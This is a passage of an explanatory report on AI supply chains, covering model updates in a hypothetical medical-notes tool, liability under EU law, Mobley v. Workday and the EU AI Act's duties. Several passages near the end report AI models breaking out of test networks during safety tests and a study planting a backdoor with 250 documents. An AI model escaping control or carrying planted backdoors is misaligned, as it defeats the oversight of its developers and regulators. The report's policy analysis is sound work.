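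The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement gives more developers and businesses access to OpenAI's most advanced models and includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has explained the protections in detail.

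For three months, companies whose programmers used OpenAI's models through Cursor did not know whether they would have to switch. They had no part in the dispute, and OpenAI gave its distrust of the new owner as the reason. A company that had approved one of OpenAI's models for writing security-critical code would have needed to test another model before its programmers could rely on it.

Cursor's size may have helped it. Clubic cites a suggestion by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to lose such a popular tool while trying to increase revenue before going public. This is speculation, but the medical firm would clearly have less bargaining power. Switching would also be harder for the firm than for Cursor, which already offered other companies' models, because the contractor would first have to fine-tune a new model.

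### An update to the medical-notes tool

Suppose the medical firm discovered after release that its tool was listing discontinued drugs as current. As a simple remedy, it gave the tool a standing instruction to leave out any drug the doctor had stopped. It then tested the tool on 200 consultations in which a doctor stopped a drug for good, and found no mistakes.

The AI company now announces a new version of the base model and says it will retire the old one in three months. The new version does better on medical exam questions. The contractor fine-tunes it on the same transcripts as before, and the tool passes again when the firm repeats its test on the 200 consultations.

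But the new version applies the standing instruction more broadly. When a doctor tells a patient to pause warfarin for five days before an operation, the old version kept the drug on the list, while the new one leaves it out. If a colleague relies on the note after the operation, the patient may not restart the blood thinner and could have a stroke. The firm's test could not reveal this because the firm had chosen the 200 consultations to catch the old version's mistake, and none of them includes a paused drug.

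The doctors may not notice either. They have learned that the tool sometimes lists too many drugs, so they look for extra ones, and nobody has told them that the model changed. The AI company sees only an improvement in its own results, and the contractor and labelling firms have done nothing differently. Once the old version is gone, the medical firm cannot restore it, because it does not control the model. It can still rewrite the instruction, but only if it discovers the problem.

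The best time to discover such a mistake is during the three months when both versions are available. With the hospitals' permission, the firm could run a few thousand recent consultations through both and ask clinicians to review every case where the two lists of medicines differ. They would then notice the missing warfarin even though nobody had thought to test for it. Repeating the old test is much less likely to reveal a problem, even for mistakes it covers. If the update raised the rate of a dangerous error from one note in 1,000 to one in 200, a test of 200 consultations would still show no errors about 37% of the time.

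### Are product makers prepared for this?

Many developers who build on other companies' models don't seem to work this carefully. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 of them, surveyed another 86 and compared their concerns with 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. The developers were generally well aware of safety problems such as biased answers and leaked data, but their practices varied widely and were often inadequate when they were preparing a project and choosing a model.

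A firm decides how dependent it will be on a supplier when it chooses a model. At that point it can ask how long the supplier supports each version, how much notice it gives and who hosts the model. Changing models after fine-tuning and testing is much more expensive. Gao and colleagues found that developers lacked good methods for monitoring and maintaining a system after release, and that poor documentation made their work harder. Developers' main complaint was a lack of guidance from policies and regulations.

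The study probably makes practice look better than it is. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, and only 13 gave an interview; the other five interviewees came from the researchers' network. People who agree to talk for an hour about their work, including its safety, are likely to care about it more than most. The survey relied on developers to describe their own practices, and nearly half of its respondents had only one or two years' experience of deep learning. The study is better evidence of which steps developers neglect than of how many developers neglect them.

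### Keeping a fixed copy

A firm can avoid most of these changes by using an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the medical firm runs its own copy, nobody else can update it, retire it or send its requests elsewhere, and the transcripts can stay on the firm's own computers. The firm's earlier tests remain valid as long as the software, the instructions and the tool's job stay the same. With a fixed copy, the tool would have kept listing the paused warfarin correctly. Moore recommends self-hosting for companies that can manage it.

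The original maker of a model cannot correct copies that it does not control. If it discovers that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, it can fix a version on its own servers for every customer at once. For downloaded copies, it can only publish a warning and a new version, then hope that everyone with the old version hears about the problem, installs the replacement and tests it. The maker may not know who has the old version, because people can pass copies on.

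The maker of an open-weight model also loses the power to cut off a customer it distrusts once that customer has downloaded the model. It therefore cannot threaten withdrawal to obtain stronger protections, as OpenAI could with SpaceX. And the customer can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Withdrawal is a danger to firms that depend on a model, but it is also one of the few ways a maker can respond to misuse.

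A model that never changes can also become less safe. Doctors will start to prescribe drugs that came onto the market after its training, and the model may mistake them for older drugs with similar names. The firm's original tests would still give the same results, because they include only the older drugs.

Some firms download an open-weight model but run it on another company's computers, or pay a host that already offers it. They can still move the model elsewhere, but they lose some of the protection of running it on their own computers. The host may log requests. It may also replace the model with a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, so the firm has to test the model as that host runs it.

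For a narrow task such as writing medical notes, a fixed copy is probably safer if the firm has people who can run it securely, follow the maker's warnings and install corrections. A firm without such people may be better off with a hosted model, despite the unwanted changes, because the supplier will also make repairs that the firm would never make itself.

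## Who answers for harm when several organisations built the system?

A patient who bleeds after taking two blood thinners needs somebody to explain the mistake and pay for its consequences, whichever company's model, labels or instructions put both drugs on the list. The medical firm sold the tool, but it relied on a base model it could not repair and on labellers it had never heard of. Its suppliers can say they did what their contracts required.

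### The problem of many hands

The *problem of many hands* is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make this problem worse, because the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the decision that led to it. In the medical example, the visible cause is a doctor's click approving the note, which is far from the decision about what labellers should mark.

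Nissenbaum returned to the argument in a later paper on machine learning, co-written with Cooper, Laufer and others. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how the difficulty arises at several levels. Inside a company, nobody makes every decision about a program. Different teams write different parts and add outside software. The finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that may be faulty. Machine learning adds people who define the task, choose the data, compare trained versions and monitor the result. It also adds ready-made models, each already built by many people.

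Cooper and colleagues think researchers can solve the technical problem of tracing a harm through these stages. That seems too optimistic for some faults in fine-tuned models, where base training and fine-tuning have shaped the same weights.

Nissenbaum also warned that developers excuse errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy, whose makers could dismiss any missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. This excuse is easier to make in a supply chain. If the labelling contract allows 2% of labels to be wrong and the fine-tuning contract allows 3% of notes to be wrong, an error that injures a patient may fall within both allowances.

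### Blame, accountability and liability

Cooper and colleagues separate three ideas that the word "responsible" tends to run together.

*Moral responsibility* is about blame. According to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. *Accountability*, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it, is a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a *forum*, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee, which can question the actor, judge it and possibly punish it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate the victim. It often depends on fault, but under *strict liability* a company has to pay even if nobody can show that it was careless.

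An organisation may have to explain harm or pay for it even if nobody is to blame. The labeller who left "stop" unmarked helped cause the patient's bleeding but was following instructions, so blaming them would be unfair. A manager at the medical firm who never asked how the tool handled discontinued drugs is easier to blame. But the hospital could demand an explanation from the firm without first deciding which of the firm's employees was at fault, and a court applying strict liability could order the firm to pay even if none of them was.

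### The accountability horizon

Most work on the problem of many hands assumes that everyone involved belongs to one organisation. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this assumption no longer holds. Several organisations now produce the result together while the system runs, each controlling its own part. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that others own. The participants can change from one use to the next, and usually no single company controls the whole chain.

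Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its chain. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. In the medical example, the medical firm's horizon falls just beyond the main labelling firm, which is why it has never heard of the subcontractor. In the other direction, the AI company knows that the medical firm is a customer, but may not know that doctors use the notes to renew prescriptions.

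Risks are hard to assess because the company that knows how a model was made often does not know how people use it, while its customers know how they use it but often not how it was made. This limited knowledge of other organisations also causes trouble after an accident, because a company that does not know who might later ask for an explanation cannot tell which records to keep.

Even a persistent customer may be unable to find out more about an AI system from its supplier. Gansky used a freedom of information request to obtain three years of emails between public planners in Oregon and the company that supplied their AI technology. The planners insisted on transparency, and the resulting conflict showed how trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements limited it.

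A court can trace the companies involved further than a customer can. It can order the medical firm to hand over its contract with the main labelling firm, learn about the subcontractor from that firm, and continue from there. The accountability horizon is therefore partly a result of ordinary business practice, and a lawsuit can extend it. But each step takes time and money, the necessary records may never have been kept, and a foreign company may be out of the court's reach.

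Cobbe and colleagues argue that accountability should depend on what each organisation does and controls, so a company that merely stores files would answer for less than one that trained the model. Their paper analyses how these supply chains work but has no data on how often victims fail to find anyone to hold to account.

### What engineers said about responsibility

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 engineers, researchers and managers who build AI systems about what they felt responsible for. The participants were based in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa and came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. All but one were men.

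The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job. Their reasons depended on their place in the chain:

- **Far upstream:** one participant compared his work to making equipment for producing pipe. If somebody turned the pipe into a gun barrel, he did not see how he could have stopped it.
- **In the middle:** an engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations from existing parts took no full responsibility for the framework he used. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed the final responsibility with the client who put the service into use.
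- **Near the user:** a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers. He also worried about depending on Facebook's hardware, because he did not trust the company.

Widder and Nafus connect these answers to *modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. This is good engineering in many respects, but programmers who work this way also learn to treat anything outside their own part as somebody else's concern. Some participants added that they could not know what thousands of customers were doing. Several teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors.

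Companies can use the same reasoning. Widder (2023) gives the example of OpenAI denying accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who labelled traumatic material.

The interviews also include exceptions, in which engineers used the partial control they had. One team disliked a client's plan to track garment workers, whose days ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and gave the project such low priority that the client went away. Another removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying people.

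With only 27 participants, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate most of the products that companies have built on large language models. Still, they suggest a practical danger separate from the legal one. If the contractor and the labelling firm each consider discontinued drugs the other's concern, neither will look for the error, whatever a court later decides about who should pay.

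### Does distributed production leave nobody responsible?

Some researchers come close to saying that no one can be held accountable when several organisations build an AI system. *No One to Blame* (2026), a literature review, argues that AI accountability is unachievable under nine conditions, and lists gaps between organisations among the causes. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

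These are real obstacles, but investigators and regulators have overcome similar ones. After the crash of ValuJet flight 592, the NTSB named failures by the airline, its contractor and the regulator, and the faults of one did not excuse the others. Hopkins and colleagues themselves mention an AI case in which the US communications regulator fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The regulator could punish the company without settling the responsibility of everyone else involved.

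There is also an argument for holding the releasing organisation responsible for the whole system. The medical firm chose its suppliers, put its name on the tool and earned money from it. If it could not find out whether the tool was safe, it could have decided not to sell it. An injured patient should not have to study the firm's contracts before making a claim.

The usual objection to holding one firm fully responsible is that it may lack the knowledge and power to prevent the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about regulated businesses that use AI, such as banks. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and some risks appear only when different companies' components interact. One organisation bearing full responsibility would therefore be liable for things it could neither know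 about nor control. Cobbe and colleagues add that pursuing only downstream companies can shield the company that built the faulty model.

This reply is a stronger argument against blaming the medical firm than against holding it liable. If the AI company concealed a known fault, it would be wrong to blame the firm for failing to see it. But someone has to bear the cost of the injury, and leaving it with the patient would be worse, because the patient had even less knowledge and control than the firm. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That will often be the releasing organisation, because it can test the complete tool, but for a fault in the base model it may be the AI company.

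The most defensible arrangement therefore lets the patient claim full compensation from the organisation that released the system, which can then recover money from any supplier at fault. Reed and colleagues similarly would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but have suppliers answer according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes assigning these responsibilities during development, which would also make it easier to establish afterwards who had failed to do what. The law can also impose duties before harm occurs, but these raise different questions from compensation.

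### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or revised Product Liability Directive, comes close to this arrangement. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software.

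The new directive settles that question. Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or the law requires. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a court must consider all the circumstances, including the foreseeable effects of other products used with the product.

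The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Lawyers call this *joint and several liability*. The companies, rather than the victim, then have to work out how much each should pay.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market takes over the manufacturer's liability. According to *eu product liability directive 101 chart*, an exception applies if the damage comes from a part that the modification did not affect. This exception makes sense for a car with new brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model because nobody can identify which weights fine-tuning left unchanged.

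The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If the medical firm had used a model that volunteers gave away, the patient could still claim against the firm but not the volunteers.

### The patient's claim

Suppose the medical firm starts selling its tool in an EU country in 2027. The tool makes the warfarin error, one of the doctor's colleagues renews both blood thinners, and the patient suffers serious bleeding.

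Under the directive, the patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The hospital's records will show the bleeding. To prove the defect, the patient can compare the note with a recording of the consultation, if one survives, or with the doctor's own account. The patient does not have to show whether the error came from the base model, the labels or the fine-tuning, because the claim concerns the finished tool. The firm can therefore be liable in this claim even if it cannot trace the fault through its supply chain.

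Causation is easier to dispute. The firm will say the doctor should have corrected the note. The patient can answer that a hurried approval was foreseeable, and that the colleague renewed warfarin because it was on the list. A doctor's mistake does not reduce the firm's liability to the patient if the defect also helped cause the injury.

The directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove. Once the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The firm may then try to prove the opposite.

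The patient could also pursue others, but would have more to prove.

| Possible defendant | What the patient would have to show | Likely defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical firm | The tool was defective and caused the bleeding | The doctor approved the note |
| AI company | The base model was itself defective and made the tool defective | The model worked until others fine-tuned it |
| Contractor | The fine-tuned model was a defective component | It did what the medical firm specified |
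| Labelling firms | Labels used only in training count as a component, and were defective | They followed their instructions |
| Doctors or hospital | They were careless, under the country's ordinary law on negligence | Relying on the tool was reasonable |

The contractor has a good defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The contractor trained the model to list every marked drug because the medical firm asked it to. The labelling firms can make much the same argument, if the labels count as a component at all.

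The claim against the medical firm is therefore clearly the strongest. It would also be fair for the firm to bear the cost, because it could have specified and tested for this constraint itself.

It would be less fair for the later update, when a new version of the base model began leaving paused warfarin off the list. If a patient failed to restart the drug and had a stroke, the firm would probably have to pay for an error that began with the AI company's decision. The directive does not allow the defence that a product was safe when first sold for updates that the manufacturer makes or authorises, and the firm tested the new version and kept selling the tool.

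### Who bears the cost in the end

After paying the patient, the firm can try to recover money from its suppliers. How much it recovers will depend largely on its contracts. These may include an *indemnity*, a promise by one company to cover another's losses from certain events. For example, the AI company might promise to cover claims arising from a fault in the base model, or the medical firm might have to promise to cover any claim arising from its own use of the model.

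The stronger party usually writes these terms. Cobbe and colleagues report that large AI providers offer small customers standard contracts, disclaim liability for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. Suppose a court awards the patient €300,000, and the AI company's contract caps its liability at one year's fees of €40,000. The medical firm would have to find the other €260,000 itself or from its insurer, even if the base model caused the whole injury.

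Such a limit does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract, and the directive prevents companies from using contracts to escape liability to victims. If the patient could prove that the base model was defective, the AI company might have to pay the full amount. But the patient has little reason to bring that harder case while the medical firm can pay.

Joint liability therefore protects the patient better than it motivates the supplier. The AI company is best able to repair the model but may pay very little when the model fails. A small labelling subcontractor, by contrast, could promise to cover every loss and then go out of business after the first large claim. A manufacturer can also agree not to seek repayment from a small software company that supplies a component. Because manufacturers may be unable to recover anything afterwards, they have a reason to check small suppliers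 before using their work.

### Mobley v. Workday

The EU directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but people cannot claim under it for discrimination alone. In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a supplier can be directly liable for discrimination when its customers use its software to choose employees.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

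Workday argues that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", as it told ITPro for *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The engineer who left final responsibility to the client gave Widder and Nafus a similar answer. The plaintiffs say that the software scored and ranked applicants and rejected some automatically. If they can prove that, Workday will find it hard to claim that the employers made every decision.

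According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue in July 2024, partly because Workday could plausibly have acted as the employers' *agent*, meaning on their behalf. On this theory, an employer that delegates the rejection of applicants to another company may also extend its legal duties to that company. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The remaining argument is that its tools put protected groups at a disadvantage, regardless of intent.

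On 22 June 2026 the judge refused most of Workday's request to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law can proceed, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California's law should not protect people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the judge disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters.

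That ruling came at a stage when the judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Workday denies the allegations. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the software disadvantaged protected groups, and Workday holds much of the evidence.

If the plaintiffs won, suppliers of software for choosing between people would find it riskier to leave the consequences to their customers. A win would probably not affect the whole supply chain, because the agency argument depends on Workday having taken over part of the employers' own job. A company that labelled Workday's training data or rented it computers has not taken over any of that job.

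## How far can a regulator reach along the chain?

To prevent injuries rather than compensate for them afterwards, a regulator has to decide in advance who must test the tool, keep records and correct faults. It usually starts with the organisation that releases the tool. Reed and colleagues point out that such duties assume the regulated firm knows the risks of its activity and can control them. The medical firm may be unable to do either. If an inspector asks how the labellers handled drugs that a doctor had stopped, the firm can only pass the question to the main labelling firm, which may have to ask its subcontractor.

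Some regulators do not accept ignorance of how an AI system works as an excuse. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for its output. However, holding firms responsible does not give them the information they lack. Reed and colleagues also warn that regulation can reward firms for not monitoring their AI closely, because monitoring produces evidence against them and firms that do little of it can claim they did not know.

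### Providers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on the *provider*. *Article 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The medical firm is therefore the provider of its tool, even though a contractor did the fine-tuning. The AI company is the provider of the base model, which the Act calls a *general-purpose AI model*.

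Providers of *high-risk* systems have the heaviest duties, including risk management, checks on training data, accuracy requirements and monitoring after release. Some uses, such as recruitment, are high-risk because the Act lists them. Others are high-risk because the AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices. The notes tool might not be high-risk if it only transcribed, but suppose it is because doctors rely on its list of medicines.

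These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for certified products, so the medical firm would have until August 2028.

### When another firm becomes the provider

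The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official copy of the amended provision, lists three ways another company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one already on the market, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the notes tool were not high-risk, but a hospital began using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The hospital would replace the medical firm as that system's provider, but the firm would have to help the hospital. The Omnibus specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

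However, the medical firm owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its tool into a high-risk system. The exception is fair to a seller who never agreed to the new use. But sellers can claim it by adding one sentence to their terms, and if most sellers do, hospitals in this position will have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

### Agreements with suppliers

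Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each third party whose models, tools, services, components or processes it uses in the system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

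The medical firm could make such agreements with the AI company and the contractor, and probably with the main labelling firm, but not with a subcontractor it has never heard of. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, examines this problem for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. The Act's text suggests a direct agreement between the provider and every supplier. But a company that built a recruitment tool on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's model, might have a contract with Microsoft and none with OpenAI.

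Schnurr proposes that information follow the existing contracts, so that OpenAI would inform Microsoft and Microsoft would inform the recruitment company. This is more practical than expecting a small firm to find every company behind its product. But the Act specifies little about OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft in such a case, and a warning, like a labelling instruction, can lose its meaning as it passes down a chain.

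The paper also proposes limiting these duties to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of and accepted such a use. Without these limits, Schnurr argues, rules meant for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services. For example, an AI agent might query a search engine whose operator does not know that a high-risk system is involved.

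That is persuasive for a search engine but less so for a base model, because the model's maker could forbid medical uses on paper while earning money from medical customers. The customer would then have to prove that the maker knew. Large suppliers would benefit from the proposed limits, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper's conclusions.

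Schnurr's test is more even-handed. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider may reasonably request about it. The medical firm could then request a detailed account of how the labellers treated medicines, but much less information from the company that hosts its website.

### What the base model's maker must disclose

The AI company has its own duties, whether or not its customers' products are high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, it must keep two sets of documents. One covers the model's training, testing and evaluation, and the AI Office and national authorities can request it. The other must give companies that build on the model a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the second set covers the model's intended tasks and the type, origin and selection of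 its training data.

This documentation should help the medical firm choose a model, but is unlikely to warn it about a particular error. Reed and colleagues note that the documentation is generic, and that a developer does not have to predict how a bank's risks in Frankfurt differ from those in London. The AI company likewise would not have to predict that its model might drop paused warfarin from a patient's list. The authorities can see more than the firm can, but they must keep what they receive confidential, so an official could know about a weakness in the base model that the medical firm had never heard of.

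Makers of open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents if the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, unless the model poses *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. Yet under Article 25, even the exempt maker of a small open-source model seems to need a written agreement with any firm that builds a high-risk system with the model, though the maker may not know who those firms are.

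### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ *FLOP* (arithmetic operations) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

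Almost no fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the base model has 100 billion parameters and the contractor trains it once on 50,000 consultations of 2,000 tokens each, that comes to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The threshold for a base model that poses systemic risk is about 55,000 times higher.

The Commission chose a high threshold to spare the many small firms that adapt models. A firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes. However, if the firm crosses it by modifying a systemic-risk model, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

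But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and the contractor's inexpensive fine-tuning was enough to put discontinued drugs on patients' lists. The law firm Orrick warns in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that when a modification falls below the threshold, it is possible that nobody will update the model's documentation. The guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change and may not know about it.

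This gap is smaller for high-risk products, because the provider of the finished system still has to document and test it. Other products may have no such safeguard. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### The first requests for information

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

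The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream companies. The medical firm could presumably use it if the AI company refused to supply the required documents.

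In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about break-ins by AI models during safety tests. Euronews called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

Some doubt whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official said that it does not apply during a test, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* gives a second argument for applying the Act: providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks from developing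 them, which could include risks from testing.

The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

These accounts mention no request to Irregular, whose test network had the open internet connection. Under the Act, information requests about general-purpose models go to the models' providers, and Irregular is not a provider. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, but each developer can count only its own.

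### Suppliers with few duties

The table applies the Act to the medical example, assuming that the tool is high-risk. Courts have not yet tested these readings.

| Organisation | Its own duties under the Act | The authority's main source of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical firm | Those of a high-risk provider | The firm itself |
| AI company | Documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports; a written agreement with the medical firm | The company itself |
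| Contractor | A written agreement with the medical firm | Mainly the medical firm |
| Main labelling firm | Probably the same agreement | Mainly the medical firm |
| Labelling subcontractor | No clear duty | The medical firm, then the main labelling firm |
| Firm that labels the AI company's data | None as a labeller | The AI company |
| Firm that tests the base model | None as a tester | The AI company |

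Labellers and testers who work on the base model have even fewer duties than those who work on the finished tool, because the requirement for written agreements applies only to high-risk systems. A rubric that rewards bad medical advice could affect every product built on the model, but the company that wrote it would have no duties to the authorities.

### California and New York

US states have written narrower laws, aimed at a few developers of the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, explain in it how they use outside evaluators, and report before each release how involved those evaluators were.

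The law does not require a developer to hire an evaluator, so a company could comply by reporting truthfully that no outsider had tested its model. It places no duties on evaluators or data suppliers, and it would not apply to the medical firm at all.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if somebody died or was hurt. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably not have counted under this part of the definition, since nobody reported an injury.

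New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates large developers but not their suppliers. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office may learn of an incident sooner than its Californian counterpart, but if a contractor is at fault, it will still depend on the developer to find out.

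California and the EU also differ on whistleblowers. California's new protections cover only a developer's own employees who work on serious risks, so they would not cover Mercor's contracted experts. The EU's whistleblower directive extends to workers at contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A labeller abroad might still find the directive hard to use, but it at least covers suppliers' workers, who may be the first to notice a problem.

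### Banks and their technology suppliers

European financial regulators have gone further in following outsourced work. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, leaves a bank fully responsible for its legal duties whatever it outsources. The bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For important services, the contract must give the bank the right to inspect the supplier and state whether the supplier may subcontract, and the bank must plan how it would stop using the supplier.

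DORA also lets European authorities supervise suppliers that many financial companies depend on. They can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They cannot force a supplier to accept their safety recommendations, but national regulators can order financial companies to stop using a supplier that ignores them, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there if it wants to keep its financial customers.

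The evidence so far shows how the system works in practice but not whether it prevents failures. In a 2024 trial, nearly 1,000 financial companies submitted their registers, and only 6.5% passed all 116 data checks, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. About half of the rest failed fewer than five checks. Even banks, which have had outsourcing rules for years, struggled to list their suppliers without errors. In November 2025, the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models.

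DORA's reach along long chains is also limited. The authorities had drafted a rule that would have made banks monitor all the subcontractors behind an important service, but the Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond what DORA authorised. Banks must still assess the risks of subcontracting, but the final version omits the monitoring rule, which would have been their most demanding duty to follow the chain.

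The UK has a similar regime for critical suppliers. Reed and colleagues, writing in mid-2026, expected it to include major AI providers by the end of the year, which would place those providers partly under financial regulation. That would help banks that use their models, but not hospitals that depend on the same companies.

### Purchasing controls for medical devices

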